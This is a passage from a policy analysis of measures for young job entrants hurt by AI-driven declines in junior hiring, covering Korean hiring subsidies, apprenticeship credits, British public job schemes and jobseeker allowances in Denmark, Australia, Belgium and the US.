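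*Government to Prepare Additional Employment Support Measures for Youth Facing 'Triple Whammy'* (Choi, 2026) reports that in June a government task force also named causes under three headings, none of which was AI: changes in the population and in industry, the preference for experienced recruits, and the war in the Middle East.

By 2030 the plan is meant to provide 100,000 jobs or work placements each in the private and public sectors, and to support at least 100,000 young founders of businesses. The government expects an employment effect of about 90,000 in 2027. About 50,000 of that is the increase in private and public places over 2026, including internships that may lead to a job. The other 40,000 are people the government expects to find work after extra training, and it acknowledges that this could take one or two years.

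Neither number is adjusted for deadweight. Some of the firms would have hired young people without support, so 50,000 more supported places would create fewer than 50,000 jobs. If a quarter of those places were jobs that would not otherwise exist, the plan would add 12,500 jobs in this way. By comparison, the number of young people in work fell by 143,000 in the year to August 2026.

According to 김's report, Korean critics argued before the government had finished the plan that spending would rise faster than employment if the money went to young people whom firms would have hired anyway. The report adds that many of the public jobs are temporary, such as posts collecting unpaid taxes, and will end when their budget does. 이데일리's *청년 취업 지원금 두배 확대 고용 경직성 안 풀면 공염불* (2026) reports other critics' doubts that subsidies and training alone can add many jobs, and points to rigid employment rules and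 a labour market divided between secure, well-paid jobs and the rest.

Most of the plan's new money goes to the young workers, although critics who raise the deadweight problem treat the plan as a payment to employers. The employer's maximum stays at 7.2 million won, or about $5,300. Workers can receive up to 18 million won in the most favoured regions, 14.4 million in other favoured regions and 4.8 million at small and medium-sized firms in the Seoul area, where the payment to workers is new. Large firms outside the Seoul area can claim an employer's payment for the first time, but only half the usual amount.

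A payment to workers mainly helps employers with vacancies and too few applicants. Large firms pay people in their twenties 3.51 million won a month on average, 1.21 million more than small firms do. A payment of 18 million won over two years is 750,000 won a month, which closes about 60% of that gap. A graduate who would have spent another year applying to large companies might accept a job at a small factory instead.

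That fits the subsidy's official purpose, which is to help young people who struggle to find work and to ease labour shortages in sectors such as manufacturing, according to the government's open-data site, data.go.kr. But an unfilled factory job is the opposite of a forgone job, because the employer wants to hire and cannot. If AI has eliminated a junior programming job, paying the applicant 18 million won does not bring the job back.

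The list of private-sector places for 2027 also supports this. Of 26,000 places, 7,000 are in farming, the most of any field, while science and technology, culture, and finance get 2,000 each. The plan could still help people who missed out on jobs exposed to AI by making other work pay better. That would be closer to compensation than job creation, and nobody would need to show that AI had caused the loss.

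The timing could also delay hiring. The government announced the higher payments in August 2026 and will introduce them in 2027. If only new recruits qualify, employers and graduates both have a reason to wait until January. The French government, by contrast, gave no warning.

Researchers could use the regional differences to measure the effect by comparing youth employment in neighbouring areas that receive different amounts, before and after January 2027. They would have to track both sides of each boundary, because a young person who crosses it for a larger payment moves a job rather than adding one. According to *청년일자리도약장려금, 2027년부터 비수도권 우대… 올해 신청 비율은 4.4:5.6* (이, 2026), 56% of this year's participants were outside the Seoul area, so there should be enough recruits on each side to study.

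### Would a subsidy move employers who can use AI?

Most of this evidence concerns modestly paid work, small firms or recessions, and in none of the studies could employers use a cheap machine instead of hiring. When employers can use AI instead, the effect of a subsidy depends on the price of AI as well as on the wage.

Suppose an accountancy firm can employ a graduate for $60,000 a year to do some routine work, such as entering and checking figures, and some work that needs judgement or contact with clients. Her work is worth $65,000 in total, so the firm would hire her. Then it buys an AI system that does the routine part cheaply. She now adds only the value of her other work, plus the small sum the firm would otherwise pay for the AI to do the routine part. The table shows two such jobs with invented numbers.

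| | Mostly routine job | Mostly non-routine job |
|---|---|---|
| Value of routine work | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Value of other work | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Value of the graduate before AI | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Price of AI for the routine work | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Value of the graduate once AI is available | $23,000 | $51,000 |
| Subsidy needed each year to restore the job | $37,000 | $9,000 |

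A subsidy of $10,000 a year would restore the non-routine job but not the routine one. It can bring back jobs that AI has made slightly unprofitable, but not the jobs that AI has hit hardest. As AI improves and takes over more of the work, the subsidy needed for each job rises.

Paying $37,000 a year for a person to do what a $3,000 system already does would also be a poor use of public money, unless the job gives her a benefit that the firm does not count. The most obvious such benefit is training, since part of its value goes to her later employers.

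A simple hiring subsidy, however, pays a firm the same amount whether it teaches a graduate to deal with clients or has her check the AI's output all day. Apprenticeship credits are one way to address this, because they depend on the training the firm provides.

A subsidy is more promising for AI-exposed work than the table suggests. Employers in these occupations can choose from many applicants, and the French credit worked best where recruiting was easy. The French credit's success also depended on wages not falling, and starting pay in exposed jobs may be slow to adjust. An early version of the Stanford payroll study found that young workers' employment in these jobs had fallen much more than their pay.

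Managers may also be less committed to AI than the arithmetic implies. On average, the German managers surveyed by Rost and Stephany were nearly undecided between AI and a beginner for standardised work, so a modest payment might sway some of them. The survey did not mention subsidies, so it does not show how many.

A cheap way to find out would be to repeat the survey and tell a random half of the managers that the government would pay a given sum for each recruit. Varying the sum would show how much it takes to change a manager's mind. The answers would be hypothetical, but they could help a government decide whether to run a proper trial. The trial would offer the subsidy to randomly chosen firms, record their use of AI and compare their junior headcount with that of the other firms several years later.

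The firms that matter most would be the hardest to persuade to hire more entrants. The fall in junior coding jobs after GitHub's contract reviews was at large companies, where a payment of a few thousand dollars is small compared with a programmer's salary. The French credit excluded such firms, the American credit of 1977 capped what they could claim, and South Korea offers them half as much as it offers small firms, and only outside the Seoul area. Those limits save money, since large firms would hire many people without a subsidy. But they also mean that economists have very little evidence on how hiring subsidies affect the kind of employer that has been leaving junior posts unfilled because of AI.

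## Funding apprenticeships and public entry-level jobs

A hiring subsidy can restore a wage without restoring the training that used to come with a first job. Governments can try to restore both by paying firms to take on apprentices, who earn a wage while learning an occupation under a written agreement, or by paying for entry-level jobs outright, often in public services and charities.

### Why firms train too little

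A trained worker is more productive for decades, but the firm that trained her benefits only until she leaves. Suppose an accountancy firm spends $160,000 over two years on a graduate's pay and the time of senior staff who teach her. Before AI, she does $150,000 of work in those two years, much of it routine, so training her costs the firm $10,000. Once trained, she brings in $10,000 a year more than she costs. If she moves to a rival two years later, the firm will have recovered $20,000.

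Now AI takes over some of the routine work, so a trainee does only $120,000 worth. Training her costs $40,000, and the firm still gets back $20,000. It therefore stops hiring graduates, even though the rival would also have gained from her training.

In this example $20,000 is enough to change the firm's decision, and a government could supply it in three ways.

A wage credit pays the firm while the apprentice trains. It arrives early, which helps small firms, but the firm receives it even if the apprentice learns little or drops out.

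A training levy charges all employers and gives the money to those that train. If ten accountancy firms each pay $2,000, the fund covers the $20,000, and the rival that recruits trained staff pays its share. A levy addresses poaching most directly and needs no general taxation. But firms want to recover what they pay in, and may spend it on courses they would have bought anyway. Britain has charged large employers 0.5% of their pay bill since 2017, and many used the money to train existing staff, including managers. Apprenticeship starts there have fallen by 40% over the past decade, according to the UK government's *Government's Jobs Guarantee turns promise into paycheques for young people* (2026), though other apprenticeship rules changed in the same period.

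A firm receives a completion payment only when the apprentice finishes. This rewards the firm for teaching apprentices rather than using them as cheap labour, but the firm bears all the risk that the apprentice quits halfway. Paying part of the money during training and the rest at the end would share that risk between the firm and the funder.

### The WAGES Act

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a wage credit for apprentices on 30 April 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. Under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Apprenticeship Growth and Education Support Act* (2026), or WAGES Act, the government would refund half of an apprentice's wages for up to two years. It would count at most $5,000 of wages a quarter, so the credit could reach $10,000 a year per apprentice.

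It would also refund half of the firm's spending on the program, such as classes, supervision and extra pay for mentors. The spending that counts has a separate quarterly limit of $5,000 or $2,500 per apprentice, whichever is higher, up to a total of $50,000. The table shows the most that firms of different sizes could receive.

| Apprentices at the firm | Wage credit per quarter | Program credit per quarter | Total per apprentice per year |
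|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $15,000 |
| 100 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $11,000 |

The credit is refundable, so a firm that owes little tax would receive cash. Large firms, which earlier hiring credits excluded or capped, could also claim it for any number of apprentices.

The two-year limit makes more sense for training than for an ordinary job. In the earlier example of two graduate jobs, the mostly non-routine one needed a subsidy of $9,000 a year once AI was available. If two years of teaching raise the graduate's value by more than $9,000 a year, the job can continue without the subsidy. The mostly routine job needed $37,000 a year, well above what the credit offers, and would probably need that much every year.

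The bill's main weakness is deadweight, because it does not require firms to take on more apprentices than before. It covers only apprentices who sign up after it becomes law, but a construction company that already recruits 20 a year could still collect $400,000 in wage credits for each year's intake. An accountancy firm could register its existing graduate scheme as an apprenticeship and collect the same amount per apprentice. The bill includes no levy and no payment for completion.

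### France's apprenticeship boom

In July 2020 France began paying employers €5,000 for the first year of an apprentice under 18 and €8,000 for an older one. The payment covered apprentices studying for qualifications up to master's level, whereas the previous one had gone only to smaller firms, for apprentices seeking lower qualifications. The number of new apprenticeship contracts rose from about 370,000 in 2019 to about 840,000 in 2022, with most of the growth in higher education.

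As a rough estimate, if firms would have kept signing 370,000 contracts a year without the bonus, at least 44% of 2022 contracts were deadweight, and each additional contract cost about €14,000 in bonuses for an adult. But a 2018 reform had already made it much easier to open training centres, which received money for each apprentice. If that reform would have produced half of the growth anyway, only 28% of the contracts were additional, and each cost about €29,000.

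An additional apprenticeship does not always add a job. A business student hired as an apprentice might otherwise have worked for the same company as an intern, or joined it on an ordinary contract after graduating. Such students usually find work fairly easily, so a payment for hiring them is more likely to be wasted than a payment for hiring a 17-year-old without qualifications.

The bonus was only part of public spending on apprenticeships, which Bruno Coquet of OFCE, a French economic research institute, put at about €25 billion in 2023, including tuition and tax exemptions. The bonus was a flat €6,000 that year. In 2025 the government cut it to €5,000 for apprentices at firms with fewer than 250 employees and €2,000 for most apprentices at larger firms.

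The French figures should not reassure supporters of the WAGES Act, which would also pay for every new apprentice. But they show that firms respond quickly to generous payments, and that apprenticeships can spread well beyond manual trades.

### Apprenticeships in office work

A credit for apprentices can help people who miss out on junior office jobs only if employers offer apprenticeships in office work. German firms have long trained bank clerks, industrial clerks and IT specialists this way, and in Britain people can qualify as software developers, accountants and solicitors through apprenticeships. In the United States, construction has long been the largest field for apprenticeships.

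The WAGES Act would cover any occupation with a registered program, but its findings show which employers Senator Young has in mind. They list eleven fields, including construction, manufacturing, health care and hospitality, but not finance, law or accounting. Information technology is the only listed field at the centre of the fall in junior hiring.

An American accountancy firm could register an apprenticeship program, but it would have to write training standards, arrange classes and get approval, which a large firm could do more easily than a small one. Apprentices also learn by doing useful work, so a firm that gives the simplest work to AI has to find something else for them to learn from. Even in Germany, which has an apprenticeship tradition, many of the firms that Rost and Stephany surveyed expect to hire fewer beginners because of AI.

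### Britain's Future Jobs Fund

If firms will not hire beginners even with help, a government can pay for the whole job. Britain did this after the financial crisis with the Future Jobs Fund, which placed about 105,000 people in jobs lasting at least six months between October 2009 and March 2011. Most were aged 18 to 24 and claiming unemployment benefit. Employers, mainly public bodies and charities, received up to £6,500 per job. The work had to take up at least 25 hours a week, pay at least the minimum wage, benefit the local community and be work the employer would not otherwise have done.

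The Department for Work and Pensions' *Impacts and Costs and Benefits of the Future Jobs Fund* (2012) compared 12,130 young participants with similar claimants who had not taken part. In the first six months, participants were 25 percentage points less likely to have an unsubsidised job, because they were busy with their subsidised ones. After that they became more likely than the comparison group to have one. Two years after starting, the difference was 11 percentage points, which implies an employment rate of about 50% instead of 39%.

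Over the whole two years, the early loss almost cancelled the later gain, so participants spent only 12 more days in ordinary work. The case for the program therefore depends on how long the gain lasted after the study ended.

| Per participant, 2012–13 prices | Participants | Employers | Government | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +£4,000 | +£6,850 | −£3,100 | +£7,750 |
| Some jobs taken from other people | +£4,000 | +£6,850 | −£4,300 | +£5,350 |
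| All pessimistic assumptions together | +£1,600 | +£3,750 | −£4,300 | +£1,100 |

The estimate of £7,750 includes £2,400 that the analysts added by counting each pound received by a low-income participant as worth more than a pound to the average taxpayer. The analysts also assumed that the work was worth what employers paid for it. The bottom row shows a positive result even if the work was worth nothing and other people lost out. But the figures leave out the cost of running the program and training the recruits, which £1,100 might not have covered.

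The department thinks its method probably overstates the effect, because participants volunteered and may have been keener to work than the comparison group. The method also measured the effect only on participants. In its pessimistic case, the department assumed that 45% of the time people spent in the subsidised jobs displaced someone else's work.

Cost per job depends heavily on which jobs are counted. The Learning and Work Institute's *Future Jobs Fund*, an independent evaluation, gives a net cost of £3,946 per participant and just over £9,000 per "job outcome", or about 43 outcomes per 100 participants. The department found only 11 extra people in work per 100, so the outcomes must include many people who would have found work anyway. Dividing the department's £3,100 by its estimated gain gives about £29,000 for each additional person in ordinary work at the two-year mark.

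The government that took office in May 2010 announced the end of the program that month, two and a half years before its department published these results. *The Future Jobs Fund*, a comment from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, called the effect on participants substantial and positive and the cancellation a waste. A researcher at the institute had reviewed the method.

### Kickstart

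Britain tried again during the pandemic with Kickstart, which ran from September 2020 to March 2022. It paid the minimum wage for 25 hours a week for six months to 16-to-24-year-olds on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Private employers took part this time, but they could not use the money for existing or planned vacancies.

The National Audit Office's *Employment support* (2021) found that 96,700 young people had started placements by November 2021, while the scheme had a budget for 250,000. Each placement cost about £7,000. A committee of MPs called the early delivery "chaotic", according to BBC News' *'Chaotic' youth job scheme failing to deliver, MPs say*. The scheme eventually provided 163,000 placements.

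The government expected society to gain £1.65 for every £1 it spent on Kickstart. The National Audit Office points out that this forecast assumed at least half of the jobs would not otherwise have existed. At exactly half, each additional job cost £14,000. The figure in *Kickstart could be costing over £20,000 per new job*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, would be right if only about a third of the jobs were new. Rules against replacing planned vacancies are hard to enforce because only the employer knows what it had planned.

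The results for participants were similar to those of the earlier program. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Kickstart Scheme* (2024), 11 more participants in every 100 had unsubsidised work after two years than in a matched group of non-participants. But only three more in every 100 had stopped claiming Universal Credit. People in low-paid work can still claim it, so many of the extra jobs probably paid little or had short hours.

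Two years after people started, the government had recovered 27 pence for every pound spent, and society had gained £1.18. The evaluation projects that society's gain will reach £3.15 after five years if the effect on employment continues. Only two years of data were available, but they showed no sign of the effect fading.

Kickstart could fund only jobs that required no more than basic training, which is another drawback for people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI. A graduate who wanted to become a programmer would have gained work experience but little of what junior programmers learn.

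### Britain's schemes in 2026

Two successors were running in late 2026. The Jobs Guarantee began in six areas in the summer, and the Department for Work and Pensions' *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job* (2026) announced its extension to all of Great Britain from the end of November. The scheme pays for six months of work, for up to 25 hours a week at the minimum wage, for people aged 18 to 24 who have been on Universal Credit and looking for work for 18 months. The waiting period will drop to 12 months in April 2027, and young people leaving care will qualify from the first day of their claim, according to the department's *Care leavers to be fast-tracked into work through guaranteed jobs scheme* (2026). The first recruits at the retailer Boots took administrative, retail and warehouse roles.

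At the 2026 minimum wage of £12.71 an hour for people aged 21 and over, 650 hours of work cost about £8,300, before pensions and support.

Since June 2026, employers have been able to claim £3,000 under the *Youth Jobs Grant* (2026) for hiring someone aged 18 to 24 who has been on Universal Credit and out of work for at least six months. They receive £1,800 after six weeks and £1,200 after 18 weeks, once tax records confirm that the recruit is earning. The delayed second payment gives employers a reason to keep the recruit until then. The government expects to support up to 60,000 jobs by October 2028, which would cost up to £180 million.

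Neither scheme requires people to prove that they lack a job because of AI, but the waiting periods exclude most of the people in the earlier example of 120 missing jobs. A graduate who takes casual work after failing to find an accounting job would not qualify for either scheme because she is not out of work. Long waits reduce deadweight, but they also allow some scarring to happen before people become eligible.

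### Spending AI revenue on jobs

British schemes so far have been small compared with what some Americans propose. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, argues in *On AI* (2026) that if AI causes large job losses, the government should aim for full employment instead of paying everyone a share of AI's profits. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI to create jobs in fields with unmet needs, such as caregiving, education and public services. He calls them "double dignity jobs" because they would pay decent wages for work that helps other people live with dignity, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

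He criticizes plans to give all Americans equal payments through a universal basic income, an "AI dividend", or shares in AI companies. He accepts that the government would need to share the gains if AI concentrated wealth, but he thinks these plans underrate the purpose and social contact that people get from work. Unlike equal payments, full employment also gives workers bargaining power, because they can leave for a better offer. He expects that huge payments to everyone would crowd out spending on jobs while a lot of useful care work went undone.

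Sperling concedes that providing jobs costs more than sending cheques. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers told him in the 1930s that work camps would cost more because they had to house, feed and supervise people, but he funded them anyway. Sperling cites recent research that found participants in one of those programs, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

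His argument is stronger against equal payments to everybody than against cash in general, because a payment limited to young people with low earnings would cost far less and leave money for jobs. His argument is also mainly about a future of mass unemployment, and US unemployment is 4.1%.

*The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) proposes a smaller program that fits the present better, expanding national service for people in their twenties now and building the capacity to grow it quickly if entry-level hiring gets worse. AmeriCorps and its sister programs place about 75,000 young people a year in tutoring, conservation, disaster relief and similar work. As evidence of need, Sperling and Waldman cite Census Bureau research on graduates in the tenth of college majors most exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, these graduates were five percentage points less likely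 to find a first job, and their initial earnings fell by 13%, about as much as in a large recession.

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, calls for a mass employment program funded by a tax on AI.

### Temporary posts, skills and cost

Critics object that public jobs are temporary, but the employment gains can outlast them. Only 3% of participants were still in their Future Jobs Fund job six months after it began, yet the gain in ordinary employment was still there at two years, as was Kickstart's. Participants moved into vacancies that already existed, so these programs answer the objection only where ordinary employers are hiring. If AI permanently reduces entry-level hiring, a temporary job may just postpone the problem, and some participants will take jobs that other beginners would have got.

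It is less clear that the skills carry over to other jobs. Sperling and Waldman argue that service jobs teach people to solve problems, deal with others and work in teams, and that employers will value those skills more as AI takes over routine tasks. They also say that young people need experience and judgement to be worth more than AI, but cannot get either without a job. National service would give them some, though a year of tutoring children would help a future teacher more than a future auditor. The British evaluations support a weaker claim, that six months of work makes unemployed benefit claimants more employable. Most of the claimants they followed were not aspiring accountants or programmers.

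Cost is the hardest objection to answer, because neither British program paid for itself from the government's point of view within two years. Supporters can reply that this is the wrong test, since the government also pays for schools that never return their cost in tax. Society as a whole came out ahead in every scenario for the earlier fund, but that result is sensitive to how many other people the subsidised workers displaced. Scale is also a problem, because doubling national service would add about 75,000 places a year, or 5% of the white-collar shortfall of 1.5 million that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated.

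### Cost, skill and speed

The table compares the designs, assuming that half of the places in each are additional jobs. The costs are gross, so they do not subtract taxes recovered or benefits saved.

| Design | Cost per place | Cost per additional job | Training | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAGES Act credit | $20,000 to $40,000 over two years | $40,000 to $80,000 | Towards a recognised occupation | Slow where firms must first register a program |
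| Kickstart | £7,000 for six months | £14,000 | Basic | 96,700 starts in 14 months |
| Jobs Guarantee | About £8,300 in wages for six months | £16,600 | Basic, with personal support | First area-based starts in 2026 |
| Youth Jobs Grant | £3,000 | £6,000 | None required | As fast as employers recruit |

The ranking changes with the length of the job. A Kickstart placement provided 650 hours of work, a little over a third of a full-time year, so an additional full-time year cost about £39,000. An apprenticeship lasts two years or more, and the credit would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for each additional year. The public cost is lower because the firm pays the rest of the wage. This comparison favours apprenticeships if half of them are additional, but France's experience suggests the share could be much lower. The share may be higher for public jobs, because a charity that hires someone who has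 been unemployed for a year was less likely to have hired them anyway.

Public jobs programs have the better record of expanding quickly where the systems to run them already exist. The Future Jobs Fund went from 480 starts in its first month to 12,080 in its sixth. French apprenticeships also grew quickly, but they built on a large existing system, which American office employers lack.

The designs also suit different people. A public job is better for someone no employer will hire, and it can begin within months, but only an apprenticeship leads into the occupation where the job is missing. To limit waste, a government could pay the credit only in occupations where payroll records show a shortfall of young workers. Within those occupations, it could pay only for juniors above a threshold set somewhat below the firm's recent headcount, as in the French research on hiring credits. Holding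 back a third of the money until the apprentice qualifies would give the firm a reason to keep teaching her after the first two years of wages had been paid.

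## Supporting entrants who have no lost job to show

Apprenticeships and public jobs help only the people who get a place. Everyone else looking for a first job needs money to live on, and in the United States few of them qualify for unemployment insurance.

### Why American unemployment insurance leaves out beginners

Each state pays unemployment benefits only to people who earned enough in a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. A graduate who studied full time until May and claims in June has little or no earnings from that period. Summer jobs may not pay enough to reach the minimum, and someone who left one to go back to college normally counts as having quit.

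The system also misses most other unemployed people. Fewer than 30% received benefits in 2023, according to *How Congress Can Fix UI* (2024), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-paid workers. During the pandemic Congress created a temporary program for people outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2020) pointed out that it too failed to reach recent graduates and other new entrants.

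New entrants don't qualify for unemployment insurance because it is funded by a tax employers pay on wages and replaces part of a lost wage. To pay people who have never had a wage, a country must either waive the work requirement or pay them outside the insurance system.

### What Denmark and Australia pay

In Denmark, graduates who join an unemployment insurance fund can claim benefits without having worked. Their course must have lasted at least 18 months and led to a vocational or professional qualification, and they must join within 14 days of finishing, according to Økonomisk Analyse's *Dagpenge til nyuddannede* (2018), a Danish government analysis. The table gives the 2026 rates from Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Vejledning om satser mv. på arbejdsløshedsforsikringens område 2026* (2025), the employment ministry's official guide. A krone is worth about 15 US cents.

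| Full-time insured claimant | Kroner a month | Share of ordinary maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker, ordinary maximum | 22,041 | 100% |
| Graduate with dependants | 18,074 | 82% |
| Graduate without dependants, first three months | 15,759 | 71.5% |
| The same graduate afterwards, aged 30 or over | 13,690 | 62% |
| The same graduate afterwards, under 30 | 10,838 | 49% |

A graduate under 30 without dependants who stays unemployed for a full year therefore receives about 145,000 kroner, or roughly $22,000. Payments stop after a year, and someone who has belonged to a fund for less than a year waits a month for the first one, according to the trade union 3F's *Dagpenge til nyuddannede* (2026). In May 2023 Denmark cut the maximum period from two years to one, introduced the lower rate after three months and added a language requirement, according to A-kasser.dk's *Options for graduates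 after 1 May 2023*.

Australia pays job-seekers a means-tested allowance from general taxation, with no fixed time limit, whether or not they have ever worked. A single person aged 22 or over without children gets roughly A$800 a fortnight. Younger people usually get less, and their parents' income often reduces the payment. *Switching from an Inclining to a Zero-Level Unemployment Benefit Profile* (Cockx, Declercq and colleagues, 2020) notes that Australia pays people as soon as they register but imposes very strict job-search rules.

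### A jobseeker's allowance for the United States

American campaigners have wanted something similar for about a decade. Seven senators, led by Ron Wyden of Oregon, included a jobseeker's allowance in the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which went to the Finance Committee that July.

The allowance would be $250 a week in 2027 and would rise with prices. It would last 26 weeks, with extra blocks of 13 weeks when unemployment is high. Applicants would need to be at least 19 or have finished high school. They would also need to be available for at least eight hours' work a week, keep a record of their job search and accept suitable offers. Their income in the previous tax year could not exceed the Social Security earnings ceiling, which almost no student would reach. Parents' income would not count.

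A person could receive at most $6,500 over 26 weeks, about 9% of the $70,400 that a missing first job cost in the earlier example. The bill also cuts the allowance by 75 cents for every dollar a claimant earns above a quarter of the allowance, and removes it entirely once earnings exceed $250 a week. The graduate in that example who spent a year in casual work at $20,000, or about $385 a week, would get nothing.

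NELP's *Why Today's Graduates Need a Jobseekers' Allowance* describes the allowance as support while people find a good job. It would support someone with no work at all, but it would give others a reason to turn down casual shifts.

### Does the money slow people's search?

In theory, a benefit lets people search less hard and wait for a better offer. Waiting costs public money, but it could lead to a job that suits the person better.

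*Analyse om søgeadfærd for dagpengeledige dimittender*, by the Danish government's Reformkommissionen, followed about 43,000 graduates on unemployment benefits through the official log where they report their job applications. They logged an average of 6.2 applications in the first month and about seven a month from the third month on. Those who were out of work for six months also searched farther away, with the typical distance rising from 12.5 to 16.9 kilometres. This is weak evidence of effort because the rules require 1.5 to two applications a week, and people gain nothing by logging more. The figures also don't show how hard the graduates would have searched without benefits.

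Belgium provides a better test. Young people there could claim an allowance after a year of looking for work, even if they had hardly worked. In 2015 it paid €818 a month to a person living alone and €425 to one living with parents. On 31 December 2014 the government decided, without warning, to withdraw the allowance from anyone who had started that year of job search at 24 or older. Cockx and his co-authors compared master's graduates who lost their entitlement with slightly younger ones who kept it.

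In Flanders, the reform raised the share who took a temporary agency job within six months from 9.0% to 12.3%. It had no significant effect on moves into more stable jobs or on the chance of being in work 6, 12 or 18 months after registering. *Scrapping the entitlement to unemployment benefits for young labour market entrants*, a working paper from Belgium's central bank, reports that the reform also did not raise employment among young people who had dropped out of school.

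These graduates lost a payment that was still months away, so the results may not apply to payments that start immediately. Danish evidence suggests that the duration of benefits matters. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Beskæftigelseseffekterne af en kortere dagpengeperiode* found that cutting the maximum period for all claimants from four years to two moved more of them into work, beginning after only six months of unemployment. The cut also moved more people off benefits without a job.

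The employers' federation Dansk Industri reported in 2024 that graduates' share of insured unemployed Danes fell from nearly a third to about a fifth after the 2023 cuts. But halving the benefit period removes long-term claimants from the count whether or not they find work, so the drop is not proof that the cuts created jobs. Belgium began applying stricter limits in 2026, and about 19,000 people lost benefits in the first wave. The government had expected a third of them to turn to municipal welfare offices, but early figures suggested that more did, according to Brussels Signal's *Long term Belgian unemployed rush to social welfare after entitlements run out* (2026).

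An allowance of six months to a year therefore seems unlikely to keep many entrants out of lasting jobs, though a much longer one might.

### Choosing who qualifies

A government that wants to pay entrants because of an estimated loss, instead of offering them ordinary income support, has to take several more decisions:

1. Define the group whose loss it will estimate.
2. Choose a test that each applicant can pass with existing records.
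3. Choose an indicator that starts the payments, and another rule that stops them.
4. Set the amount.
5. Decide who pays, and how to find out whether the scheme works.

Nobody knows who would have been hired without AI, so no test in the second step can identify the people it harmed, and each test produces different errors.

| Test | Record needed | People it wrongly misses | People it wrongly pays |
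|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | Birth certificate | Late entrants, such as new parents returning to study | Most of the age group, who found work as usual |
| Year of leaving education | College or school record | People whose search began before the cut-off year | Most of the cohort, who found work as usual |
| Field of study | Transcript | People from other fields who would have taken an exposed job | Graduates who never wanted one |
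| Region | Address | Entrants who moved away to find work | Residents whom AI did not affect |
| Months of searching | Job-search log | People who took a worse job or gave up | People who would have searched as long anyway |

An eligibility test based on field of study would become outdated as quickly as the exposure ratings behind it, though it looks like the most precise option. A student who chose marketing because it seemed safe could graduate before anyone added it to the list of exposed fields.

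The best eligibility test is probably that a person left education in a recent year, has searched for work for three months and has low earnings. Requiring low earnings instead of no earnings would include people who have taken casual work. It would also pay some people who chose part-time work, but a limit on total payments could keep the scheme affordable.

### Choosing what switches it on

An AI-specific trigger might start payments when young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls 10 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. For 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data and 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, so payments would start only if the trigger used ADP's data.

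The legislation would have to specify the method as well as the data source. The Stanford team's two measures gave 13% and 15% on the same payroll data, so only one of them would meet a 14% threshold. Payroll data arrive monthly but belong to a private company whose clients change. The survey is public, but its results come out once a year, months after the year ends.

In the earlier example of 1,000 entrants, 120 jobs are missing because of AI if the payroll figure describes their labour market, and 20 if the survey figure does. Half of the people affected are still searching for work after three months, and the other half have taken worse jobs. Another 80 entrants would have been searching at that point in any year. The scheme pays $6,500 to everyone who has searched for three months.

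| Number of people | If the payroll figure is right | If the survey figure is right |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll trigger fires: harmed by AI and paid | 60 | 10 |
| Payroll trigger fires: not harmed by AI but paid | 80 | 80 |
| Payroll trigger fires: harmed by AI but not paid | 60 | 10 |
| Survey trigger stays off: harmed by AI but not paid | 120 | 20 |

If the payroll figure is right, relying on the survey leaves all 120 people without help. Relying on the payrolls when the survey is right costs $585,000 and reaches ten people harmed by AI, or $58,500 each. Even when the payroll trigger is correct, 57% of the money goes to people who would have been looking for work anyway, and half of the people AI harmed get nothing.

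A simple indicator, the share of these entrants who find some kind of work within three months, works better here because no one needs to know AI's effect to use it. That share is normally 92%. It falls to 86% if 120 jobs are missing and to 91% if 20 are, so a rule that starts payments below 90% would apply in the first case but not the second.

An ordinary recession would also set off this trigger, which matters only if the government wants to exclude recessions. And it would miss a year in which nearly everyone affected took a worse job, so a second indicator should track young people's starting pay.

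Triggers designed for recessions may also respond poorly to slow change. One trigger in Wyden's bill extends ordinary unemployment benefits when the national unemployment rate is at least half a point above its lowest three-month average in the past year. The unemployment rate of recent graduates rose 1.6 points over three years, or about 0.53 points a year if it rose steadily. That would barely meet the threshold, and a slightly slower rise would never meet it, however long it lasted. A rule for entrants should compare the current rate with a fixed period, such as the five years before the pandemic.

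The amount raises the same difficulty as the trigger. Suppose the government promised to cover half of the cohort's estimated loss and 140 people claimed. Using the earlier range of $1,500 to $13,600 per cohort member, each claimant would get between about $5,400 and $48,600, depending on how long economists assumed the damage would last. With a flat weekly sum, people would at least know what they will get.

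### Whether the cause should matter

Trade adjustment assistance required evidence of the cause, and OnLabor's *How trade displacement history can prepare for AI displacement now* treats that program as a starting point for help with AI. Limiting payments to people harmed by AI would allow larger payments. In the example, dividing $910,000 among all 140 claimants gives each $6,500, while dividing it among the 60 harmed by AI would give each about $15,200. If AI companies were paying, the limit would also be fairer to them, since they could reasonably object to paying the other 80. Voters may also support compensation for a specific injury more readily than a new benefit for anyone who can't find work.

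Limiting aid to entrants harmed by AI would require proof that no applicant could supply, and certifying a whole occupation would depend on estimates that disagree. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* doubts whether the government can reliably attribute even layoffs to AI. Checking claims would also delay aid, while the worst of the earnings loss comes in the first year. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) draws three principles from the trade program: speed, commitment and agency. Two jobless graduates with the same debts also need the same help, even if one can't find work because of AI and the other because of high interest rates.

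Governments compensate people for particular harms, such as workplace injuries, without paying everyone who is equally badly off, but they can usually identify who was injured. When they can't, requiring proof of cause mostly excludes people who were harmed, so it is better to help entrants regardless of cause. Estimates of AI's effect are still useful for deciding how much to tax AI companies and which occupations need hiring credits, because errors in those decisions are spread across many firms, while an error in eligibility can leave one person with nothing.

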